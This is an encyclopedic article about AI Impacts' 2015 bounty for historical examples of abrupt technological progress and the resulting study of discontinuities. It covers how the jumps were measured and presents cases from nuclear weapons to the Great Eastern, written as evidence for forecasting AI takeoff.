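# AI Impacts' bounty for examples of discontinuous technological progress

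## The bounty and the question behind it

In August 2015 AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, offered a cash bounty of roughly $50 to $500 for each good historical example of a technology that had improved abruptly (AI Impacts, 2015). The group wanted the examples as evidence about artificial intelligence. If other technologies have occasionally improved far faster than their earlier pace, AI might do the same, and a record of past cases would give some idea of how likely that is. The entries contributed to a longer investigation into the history of technology, and Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, published its main results in April 2020.

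Grace and Paul Christiano had started AI Impacts in 2014, after a project comparing charitable causes led them to the risks of AI and they found little research or documentation on the subject. The group collects evidence on when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, and publishes most of it online. It also surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts from 2,778 of them. Part of the group's early money came from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which shared $6.5 million among 37 researchers. In its project summary for that grant, AI Impacts said that it was studying abrupt advances in other fields of technology to judge how probable one is in AI.

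### Why forecasters ask about jumps

Whether AI advances smoothly or in a jump affects how much warning people get. If progress is smooth, each year's systems are somewhat stronger than the last, so companies and governments meet most problems in a mild form first, and a safety method that worked on one generation has a fair chance of working on the next. After a jump, a system with some dangerous ability could arrive while everyone was still preparing for a much weaker one. Jeremy Hsu, who covered the bounty for *Discover* magazine, wrote in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that a steady rise could give societies time to adapt, whereas the overnight appearance of an extremely capable AI might cause huge problems.

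The worry belongs to a wider debate about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Definitions vary a little. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) defines takeoff as the period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, all of which took place within 2027 in their scenario *AI 2027*. (Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier worked on the AI Impacts investigation.) A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump, since progress might speed up step by step and still become too fast for people to manage. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had this kind of acceleration in mind when they warned about the automation of AI research. AI Impacts was looking for something narrower, a sudden break above the trend, which it called a discontinuity.

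There are no past AI takeoffs to study. Forecasters in that position often start with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases, called the reference class. For example, an insurer who knows nothing about a particular house still knows roughly what share of similar houses burn down each year, and can raise that figure on learning that the house has a thatched roof. For AI, the reference class would be past technologies. If only one technology in fifty had ever made a jump of a given size, anyone who expected such a jump from AI would need to explain what makes AI different. The same prediction would need much less defending if the share were one in three.

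AI Impacts has itself argued from base rates. A summary in its *Locality of AI Transition* states that no argument the group had seen convinced it to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". A weakness of this method is that the forecaster has to decide which technologies are comparable. Explosives, bridges and computer programs improve for different reasons, so a forecaster who counts only software may get a different base rate from one who counts every technology.

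### What the offer asked for

*Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015), published on 7 August, the day after the terms went up, presented the scheme as an experiment with an unusual research method. The method is appealing because abrupt improvements are scattered through the histories of hundreds of technologies, and a metallurgist or a naval historian may know of one that a handful of researchers in Berkeley would never come across.

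Entrants only had to email one paragraph describing their example, along with sources. AI Impacts wanted the claim in the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", where a metric is a measured quantity that can be tracked over time, and illustrated this with an invented machine called the boliolicopter. The sources would probably have to include at least one series of measurements over time. The required form excludes much of what people mean when they call an invention revolutionary. For example, the claim that the printing press abruptly lowered the price of a book would have qualified, because people can look for book prices before and after, but the broader claim that it changed Europe would not.

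AI Impacts then listed four things that would make an example better, and so worth more.

- Size: the ideal was a change of more than 20 times normal annual progress. The group expressed size as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.
- Sharpness: the change should happen quickly, ideally in under a year. A technology that gains thirty years' worth of progress over a decade has sped up, but people living through it would have had time to notice.
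- Breadth: a metric covering a large category beat a metric covering a small one. AI Impacts gave the example of software, where the rapid spread of one version of a program is much less interesting than the rapid spread of a whole class of programs. Narrow measures jump easily, and the question about AI concerns a very broad one.
- Rarity: each new example would tend to be worth less as the collection grew.

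Unlike the other criteria, rarity depends on which examples have already been collected, not on the technology. Rewarding it makes sense if the goal is to learn whether jumps happen at all and what they look like, since a third case is more informative than a thirtieth. It is less suited to estimating a base rate, where every case counts equally. A base rate also requires cases of smooth improvement, but the terms offered nothing for these, even when they were well documented.

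AI Impacts said it would pay according to how interesting it judged an example to be. It would accept entries that did not meet its stated preferences but kept to the spirit of the offer, and would even consider cases that merely seemed discontinuous and did not amount to many years of progress at once. It guessed that it would pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons.

AI Impacts already had two good examples. One was nuclear weapons, which it estimated were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the relative effectiveness of explosives. The other was the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much warmer temperatures than any known before. AI Impacts also mentioned a moderate example but did not name it in the bounty's terms.

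### The companion bounty

Alongside the main bounty, AI Impacts offered a smaller reward, of $20 to $100, for cases in which at least one person had acted to avert a risk that lay fifteen years or more in the future. One sentence and a citation were enough to enter. AI Impacts preferred novel risks and actions that would have been of little use if the risk had gone away. Saving money ahead of a civil war fits the second preference poorly, because savings are useful even without a war.

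The bounty's terms gave the physicist Leó Szilárd as a model answer. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw its use in explosives, and by 1936 had got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. The terms counted the Asilomar Conference, where scientists drew up safety rules for work with recombinant DNA, as a near miss because the dangers that worried them were immediate.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* explains that the purpose was again to find a reference class, this time for AI safety work. Some people had suggested that such work has an unusual set of handicaps: the problem is new, eminent scientists are mostly unconcerned, the prediction behind it is complicated, and there is little chance to learn from trial and error. Few successful efforts in history share these features. AI Impacts wanted to know whether that is because people rarely attempt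 such efforts or because the efforts tend to fail, since only the second would be a reason for pessimism.

The apparent outcome was AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*, published in April 2020 with Rick Korzekwa as primary author. It drew on 20 leads from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty, presumably this one, though the survey does not identify which leads came from entrants. Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each case and scored it out of ten on seven criteria, giving the most weight to how far ahead people had acted and how little feedback they had. The average score was 5.6. Korzekwa also scored Szilárd for comparison, at 7.24. The closest new case was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, at 7.11.

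The survey produced no clear example of the kind sought, but six cases looked worth more study. The scores are uncertain, and for more than half the cases Korzekwa's high-end estimate was above the best guess for Szilárd. The most useful finding may be that nearly everyone had more feedback than expected, even the people preparing for Hurricane Katrina, who could learn from earlier hurricanes. Korzekwa left open whether this means AI safety researchers will also get more feedback than they fear, or whether AI really is unusual.

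### Entries, delays and payment

Both bounties drew more interest than AI Impacts could handle promptly. According to a reply to a reader under Grace's announcement, there had been many submissions, new ones would wait a long time, and later ideas were now more likely to duplicate one already in the queue. AI Impacts also added a warning about a large backlog to the terms. It closed both offers on 3 November 2016, just under fifteen months after they opened.

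The bounty was one of several ways AI Impacts looked for jumps, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes its practice as of December 2019. The group also asked people on Facebook, on Quora and in private. Its researchers searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends and noted what the graphs were about, and they found other candidates while looking into something else. The total of around ninety suggestions includes all these sources, so it doesn't show how many came from the bounty.

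People could suggest a whole trend, such as the height of buildings, or a single case, such as the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. A researcher then had to find a metric with usable historical data, and often there was none. When AI Impacts wrote up its methods, around fifty suggested trends were still unexamined or unfinished, which is more than half the total if the two figures count the same things. Those trends can't be counted as failures, because some may be discontinuities that nobody has checked.

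In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) thanked Stephen Jordan, Jesko Zimmermann, Bren Worth, Finan Adamson "and others" for suggestions made in response to the bounty. Adamson is also on AI Impacts' list of past contributors, so at least one of them had a connection to the group. Among those who had sent ideas since the bounty, Grace singled out Nuño Sempere for a detailed independent study of ship sizes and of the time needed to sail round the world. The acknowledgements do not list who suggested which cases, so they do not show which of the final discontinuities the public had found.

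Some of the examples evidently came from entrants, because AI Impacts acknowledged on its methods page that it had yet to pay for suggestions it had recently found to be discontinuous. It also said that it had not investigated every submission. In April 2020, nearly three and a half years after the offer closed, Grace wrote that the group had still not finished organising payment to the people who had earned it. She apologised and said that they should hear soon.

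AI Impacts, which owed the bounty money, has since shrunk. In late November 2026 its website listed Grace as the only researcher, with two people in support roles. It listed Korzekwa, Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal, who had all worked on the discontinuity research, as past contributors. The group's recent public work has been on the surveys. As of mid-April 2026 the newest post on its blog was from October 2025. In it, Grace defended the survey's methods against common criticisms and promised the results of the 2024 round.

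## How a discontinuity was defined and measured

The bounty's terms allowed cases that only seemed abrupt. AI Impacts needed a stricter rule to compare cases as different as a bridge and an explosive, but it kept the bounty's unit, years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) counts only the years by which the progress came early. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), the researchers used judgment to decide how to extend the old trend, and most of the method's difficulties come from that judgment.

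### From a suggestion to a number of years

The researcher first had to choose a metric. In AI Impacts' example, someone reports that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, and the researcher might then look up the strength of hooks, their yearly cost, or how many fish one hook can catch. The group avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found a cheap supplier. It also avoided metrics that nearly duplicated ones already known to jump, because a jump in explosive power would appear again in any ratio that included explosive power.

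If sources put a record between 10 and 12, AI Impacts used 10. If it knew only that an improvement happened between 2010 and 2015, it used 2015. Both choices make that record's jump look smaller but the next one look bigger. AI Impacts also required at least two records before the one it was measuring, since otherwise there was no trend to compare it with.

The researcher then fitted the earlier trend, nearly always as a straight line or as exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage. Trends that did not curve upward usually got a straight line, and ambiguous ones tended to get an exponential. The rate was simply the average between the last record and an earlier one that the researcher took as the start of the current trend. For a straight line, the rest is arithmetic:

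years early = (new record − last record) ÷ yearly progress − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

With exponential growth, equal ratios take equal times, so the calculation needs logarithms:

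years early = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ ln(1 + g) − years since the last record

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth rate. Growth of 1/300 a year also adds 2 units a year when the metric is 600. With the other figures unchanged, ln(800/600) is about 0.2877 and ln(1 + 1/300) is about 0.00333. Dividing the first by the second gives about 86 years, and subtracting five leaves about 81. The answer is smaller than for the straight line because an exponential trend speeds up, and would be adding almost 2.7 units a year as it neared 800.

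*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which put it about 130 years ahead of a linear trend. If the span had instead grown by a constant percentage between the same two early records, the bridge would be only about 54 years early. On these figures, the bridge is more than a century early because the trend is assumed to be linear.

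An exponential fit can also make a jump look larger. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measured the time needed to travel round the world, first by the days saved and then by the number of times it had halved.

| Year | Change | Years early, counting days | Years early, counting halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | First two explorers to later followers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Big expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
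| 1931 | Ships to aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Military aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 | 27.5 |

Sempere noted that if travellers saved a fixed number of days every year, the journey time would eventually become negative. If the journey time instead falls by a constant percentage each year, each further day is harder to save, so the same saving represents more years of work.

### Thresholds and judgment calls

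AI Impacts recorded jumps of at least 10 years, which it called substantial. It called those under 100 years moderate and the rest large. The cut-offs are arbitrary round numbers, and a small change in the fit can move a case near one of them into a different category. For instance, Gagarin's flight is a moderate discontinuity in one column of the table but isn't counted as a discontinuity in the other.

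A jump can also look large because the trend before it is unclear. If the earlier records are few or scattered, any line through them is a guess, and it is not very surprising when the next record misses it. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it robust if it did. Grace, who made these judgments for the 2020 results, required a larger jump where the trend was more ambiguous. Only 20 of the 88 substantial discontinuities passed. The test had no formula, and someone else could reasonably have passed a few more or a few fewer. AI Impacts published the verdicts in a spreadsheet, so readers can dispute them individually.

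AI Impacts also had to judge when a metric had started to improve faster. It generally accepted a new trend at the third point, after two discontinuities in a row. Suppose the metric that went from 600 to 800 had started at zero 300 years before the 600-unit record, and that two more gains of 200 units follow at five-year intervals. The first gain is 95 years early, as before. For the second, the researcher still averages over the whole history, which now gives about 2.6 units a year, so the gain is 71 years early. For the third, the researcher uses the new trend of 40 units a year, and the gain is exactly on time.

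The metric is now improving twenty times as fast as it once did, but further progress at that pace would not count as a discontinuity. A fast AI takeoff without a sudden break could also look like this.

Catching up after a standstill doesn't count either, because the formula subtracts the years that passed. If nobody improves on 600 units for a century and someone then reaches 800, the gain is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. People at the time might well have called it a breakthrough, but AI Impacts cared about whether progress came earlier than the old trend implied, and this gain didn't.

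### The SS Great Eastern

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship of 1858 seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was 211 metres long, not quite twice the length of its predecessors. This is consistent with the difference in weight, since a ship of the same shape with five times the volume is only 1.7 times as long.

AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the British Royal Navy's ships of the line, the large warships that fought in a line of battle. The world's largest ship was always at least as large as the navy's largest, and was only about 4% larger three years before the Great Eastern, so the overall record can't have been rising much faster than the naval one. Assuming linear or exponential growth, the Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of the trend in both displacement (the ship's weight) and an old measure of cargo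 capacity.

However, a hyperbola fits the naval records better. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) reports eleven moderate discontinuities in the navy's cargo measure and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876 if progress was linear or exponential, but none in either if it was hyperbolic. On a hyperbola, size is proportional to 1 ÷ (T − t), where t is the current year and T is a fixed date at which size becomes infinite. For the naval ships, T fell in the late 1860s. Measured against a hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

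Grace pointed out that those figures could hardly have been bigger, even though they sound small. The earlier trend predicted an infinitely large ship by the late 1860s, so no ship built in 1858 could be much more than a decade ahead of it.

It is hard to say which curve is right. The hyperbola fits more than two centuries of naval records, which is some evidence for it. But a forecaster who trusted it in 1857 would have expected ships of unlimited size within about ten years, and on many measures no one built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for forty years. Sempere used that wait as the measure instead. No ship was longer until the RMS Oceanic in 1899, 41 years later, and even that ship had less tonnage. The Great Eastern counts as a discontinuity on all of these figures, but as a large one only on the 400-year figure. AI Impacts rarely looked for better-fitting curves, and it kept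 the ship among its large cases.

### Whitney's cotton gin

The trend used to measure a discontinuity has to include earlier machines. Eli Whitney did not invent the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from the seeds, as Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single Handedly Started the Civil War* points out. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* includes the earlier gins and puts Whitney's gin of 1793 only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The jump looks much larger in *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, which compares Whitney's gin with cleaning by hand. Hand cleaning took hours for each pound of cotton, while the gin could produce more than 50 pounds a day.

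Whether Whitney's gin counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric. A researcher could have counted injuries to workers or the number of gins in use. A plantation owner would presumably have cared more about the cost of ginning relative to the value of the cotton. On that metric, AI Impacts tentatively doubted that the gin was a large discontinuity, though it may have been a moderate one. Grace also found that American cotton production was already growing at the same very fast rate before Whitney's gin, and that people kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years.

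The strangest results are two obscure improvements, from 1747 and 1788, that each look more than a thousand years early. AI Impacts suspected that missing records were the reason. If several intermediate machines went unrecorded, a series of small steps looks like one large jump, and because the earlier trend was slow, that jump looks like even more years of progress. If the records of the 1747 and 1788 machines had also been lost, Whitney's gin would be measured against the same slow trend and would seem thousands of years early.

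### Objections to the definition

In the comments on Grace's results, one reader objected to measuring jumps in calendar years, because the same number of years represents very different gains in slow and fast fields. Ignoring elapsed time, a jump ten years ahead of trend is a gain of about 10% where a metric grows by 1% a year, and a 1,024-fold gain where it doubles every year. A large discontinuity, at 100 years, would need a 2.7-fold gain in the slow field and a gain of about 10³⁰ in the fast one, so almost nothing recent could meet the threshold. The reader suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technology, and suspected that AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that AI Impacts had not found discontinuous, would then qualify.

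The best reply is that AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might arrive sooner than predicted, and calendar years are the right unit for that. If a government expects a capability in 2040 and it arrives in 2030, the government has lost ten years of preparation, however fast the field was moving, because faster progress in chips doesn't speed up lawmaking.

The reply is weaker where the size of the lead matters more than its date. In a field where performance doubles yearly, a company three years ahead of the trend has a system eight times as good as expected, but the ten-year threshold would miss it. If the objection is right, there should also be fewer discontinuities in recent decades. Grace found that seven of the nine robust discontinuous events since 1900 had happened by 1960, but nine events are too few to show whether the threshold is the reason.

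The second objection came up under a later post in which Sempere judged fifty technologies for discontinuities. A commenter argued that anyone can make any development look continuous with enough archival digging, hindsight and variables to choose from. Coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, yet people were still caught unprepared. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether large groups of people were surprised, and whether events moved too fast for them to make decisions. Progress in large ships, for example, may have looked gradual to a European shipbuilder but sudden to someone in Tokugawa Japan.

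Sempere replied that the survey had not hidden jumps in this way. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, and Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity because the progress was so fast. Radar also met the commenter's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. If hindsight did hide some jumps, the survey's count would be a lower bound. Sempere conceded that some of the criticism might apply to AI Impacts, which had not classed printing as a large, robust discontinuity.

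AI Impacts' method partly guards against hindsight because it extrapolates only from records that came before the jump. But researchers still choose the metric and the curve afterwards, and a change of curve reduced the Great Eastern's discontinuity by nearly 400 years. Measuring surprise instead would be hard because it requires evidence of what people expected at the time. That evidence probably doesn't exist for the eighteenth-century cotton gin, and the answer would depend on whom one asked.

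## The cases that passed the test and those that failed it

By April 2020, AI Impacts had applied this method to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of the trends and a large one in 15. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities it found in total, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both.

One event can cause several discontinuities. For example, a new pyramid may set records for both the tallest structure and the tallest freestanding structure. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 that were both large and robust came from ten. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014, updated until December 2020) lists those ten events. The sizes below come from the group's pages on the individual cases.

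| Year | Event | Metric | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by any man-made means | 227 |
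| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers, and of weapons, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

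Five more events caused robust discontinuities of between 10 and 100 years: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009). The counts run to April 2020 and leave out later work such as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), which puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight 23 years ahead of the trend in the highest altitude a person had reached.

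The other 48 events beat trends that were too short or too irregular for the result to mean much. Columbus, for example, crossed the Atlantic much faster in 1493 than in 1492, which put his second voyage 1,465 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* suggests that luck, experience and a known destination all helped. The voyage appears three times among the 88, because passengers, messages and weapons all travelled by ship.

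### How the jumps came about

Aircraft and missiles had to be able to cross the Atlantic before their speed counted. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909. Grace estimated that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aircraft flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of around 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

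A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its maximum range is v² ÷ g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Grace calculated that even the shortest Atlantic crossing would need a speed of about 7,000 knots. The previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation aircraft in 1945.

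The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, therefore had to break the record by a huge margin to cross at all. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives a rough guess of 10,000 knots for its speed, which makes it about 500 years early. Even if that guess is badly wrong, the missile was still at least a century early. To be less early than that, it would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

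By Grace's estimate, the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. She pointed out that people could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and anyone could calculate how fast a rocket would be going once it had the range. However, forecasters had to be watching rockets, since a graph of the fastest Atlantic crossings would not have helped them predict it.

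The telegraph was already in use on land when it reached the Atlantic. According to *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, AI Impacts had expected jumps in this metric because it excludes technologies that can send messages only over land or short distances. The choice of a short message also matters, because the 1858 cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. That cable failed within weeks. Cyrus Field, who seems to have led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable, spent years raising money for a replacement, and Grace thought his persistence might have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

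Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, even counting the weight of the whole bomb, whereas the earlier figures count only the explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it around 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, somewhat more than the 6,000 years given in the bounty's terms. With a linear trend, or with early gunpowder left out, the jump is still over 3,000 years.

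AI Impacts thought the more direct cause of this jump was the enormous gap between the energies of nuclear and chemical reactions. People sometimes attribute the jump instead to the chain reaction, which needs a minimum mass of material to keep going.

There was no clear gain in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimated that an extra bomb of this kind cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the development cost is shared among the first nine weapons. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,400 in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same energy had cost about $5,600. These figures are weak evidence, because the cost of an extra bomb comes from an anecdote about a pilot's answer to an admiral just before take-off, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive. Still, a jump in cost-effectiveness nearly as large as the jump in power would probably have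 shown up.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests one reason for the difference. When people care a lot about a measure, they look hard for ways to improve it and tend to find many small improvements. Armies also cared about power per weight, but they cared more about cost.

The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 marked the start of a faster trend. Between 1911 and 1985, the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to a little over 23, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30. In 1986 a new ceramic reached 35 kelvin. The result astonished physicists, but it was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend, and Grace did not count it as a robust discontinuity. A related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin the next year. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the extra 58 kelvin would have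 taken about 141 years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the rate then rose to 5.7 kelvin a year.

The Pyramid of Djoser also began a burst of progress, but this one ended. By Grace's account, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in all-time records, because the long pause had made the average rate so low that any large gain equalled millennia of progress at that rate. Grace did not accept that jump as robust, though she accepted the tower's 54-year jump among structures standing at the time.

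Germany used the Paris Gun in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, aiming to frighten Parisians. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) gives the shells' greatest height as 42.3 kilometres. The gun was a poor weapon that fired a small payload, wore out its barrels, and could not hit anything much smaller than a city. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it, in which case the altitude record partly reflects what people wanted guns to do. The Great Eastern may be a similar case, since as far as Grace could tell it existed because Brunel thought it was a good idea.

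Grace was less sure about the George Washington Bridge. It connects New York City and New Jersey, where a bridge was unusually valuable, and its engineer relied on a new theory that a long, heavy deck would help steady itself. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020), the record spans follow neither a straight line nor an exponential, but the bridge was one of five that remained discontinuities under every linear trend the researchers tried.

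### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Penicillin seemed a promising candidate for a discontinuity. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, suggested that it might have been far more effective or far cheaper than earlier drugs, or might have abruptly changed life expectancy or the spread of disease. AI Impacts focused on syphilis, an important early use. Its *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports no discontinuity of ten years or more in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, or in cases between 1941 and 2008.

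Deaths from syphilis fell steeply, but the fastest drop came slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Patients already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", which seems to have worked nearly as well for those who took it. That drug was much more unpleasant, so penicillin's main advantage may have been that more people completed their treatment. Grace therefore looked at the total burden of treatment, including the suffering it caused. There were no ready figures for this, but the burden had already been falling fast. The magic bullet, introduced in 1910, was an advance on mercury, and from 1917 doctors also treated some patients by deliberately infecting them with malaria. Penicillin could still have been a discontinuity in the treatment of other conditions, such as pneumonia or infected wounds.

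For the printing press, AI Impacts counted the books and manuscripts produced in western Europe in the hundred years before each of a series of dates, which were fifty or a hundred years apart. The figure for 1500 was 180 years ahead of the trend, but this was not very unusual, since the figure for 900 was 162 years ahead and those for 1200 and 1550 were each more than 130 years ahead. With so few measurements and such a noisy trend, Grace did not find it surprising for a figure to be a century ahead.

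The real price of books in England also fell sharply after printing arrived. It had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper was replacing parchment, and the records are too short and uncertain to show which drop was unusual. The effect of the press is clearer in the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 soon after printing arrived.

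Someone also suggested breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel instead of the muzzle. AI Impacts looked at firing rate, where it thought the rifles were most likely to excel, and found that other guns of the time already fired about as fast. The rifles therefore failed the test on firing rate, but AI Impacts did not check accuracy or any measure that combined several qualities.

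The result for chess programs is much firmer. AI Impacts tracked the best program from 1984 to 2018 using the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, which are based on game results. No program came close to being ten years ahead of the trend. Progress was so steady that a program four years ahead in 2008 stands out on the graph.

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, is harder to judge. Programs in the contest label photographs, and AlexNet's win did much to persuade researchers to adopt neural networks. AI Impacts compared its error rate, and the logarithm and inverse of that rate, with results from the two previous years of the contest. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend on all three measures. But two years of results barely make a trend, so even a larger jump might well have failed the robustness test. Grace noted that chess and image recognition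 were the only AI trends in the investigation, which is too few to show whether AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

### Which trends jumped

AI Impacts classed a metric as a product feature if it measured a useful quality of an object, such as a ship's size, but not the object's main purpose. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Metrics closer to a product's main purpose, such as cotton ginned per worker, averaged only 0.3 discontinuities each. The three metrics meant to measure overall value had none, though they were also the hardest to measure.

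The Atlantic speed record also gives some support to the idea that progress is smoother where people try hardest. Shipping lines competed for decades to make the fastest crossing, and improvements were mostly small. Once aircraft took over, fewer people seem to have cared about the record, and it improved in larger steps.

However, the product features overlap. They account for 73 of the 88 discontinuities, and 62 of those 73 come from three subjects: building heights, ship sizes and Atlantic crossings. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times. The average of 4.6 per feature therefore reflects a few subjects more than 16 independent trends. Grace also warned that people may be better at spotting jumps in product features, which would make the features they suggested especially likely to contain some.

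Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. At least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity therefore had a sharp change of rate, compared with at most one of the 18 without. Grace concluded that someone who sees a discontinuity should expect a much higher chance of fast progress afterwards.

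The method produces part of this connection, since the first record on a suddenly steeper trend will often count as a discontinuity. The pattern also applies to trends, while most of the 88 individual jumps came without a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

Most of the discontinuities happened after 1800. This may be because technology sped up or because older records are poor.

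### Errors in the data

AI Impacts warned that its data probably contain many minor errors, judging by how often it had found and corrected them. For example, its main page dates the invention of the printing press to 1492, but Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because both dates fall between the book counts for 1400 and 1500.

The reports contain other errors and discrepancies. Grace gave the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about one mile, although a balloon had reached more than four miles in 1803. This error doesn't affect the figure of 227 years, which is based on an earlier record of about 17 kilometres. AI Impacts' list of cases dates the first intercontinental missile to 1958, a year after its first successful test. AI Impacts counted six discontinuities in the weight of the navy's ships, while Grace counted eight.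 In a January 2023 note on *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), AI Impacts acknowledged uncorrected errors but still thought that telecommunications had progressed without a jump.

Grace expected further checking to change many details but not the broad picture. She would not have been surprised if one or two events joined or left the list of robust discontinuities, but more than three would have surprised her.

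## Whether examples gathered by bounty can give a base rate for AI

AI Impacts reported several rates of discontinuity for its 38 trends. The rates differ because each has a different denominator, and a jump in AI looks very unlikely or fairly likely depending on which one a forecaster uses.

| Rate | What AI Impacts counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity (12) | All the trends it investigated (38) |
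| 0.1% a year | Large, robust discontinuities in a trend | Years of data for that trend, then averaged across trends |
| 14% | Progress that came from large, robust discontinuities | All progress in that trend, then averaged across trends |

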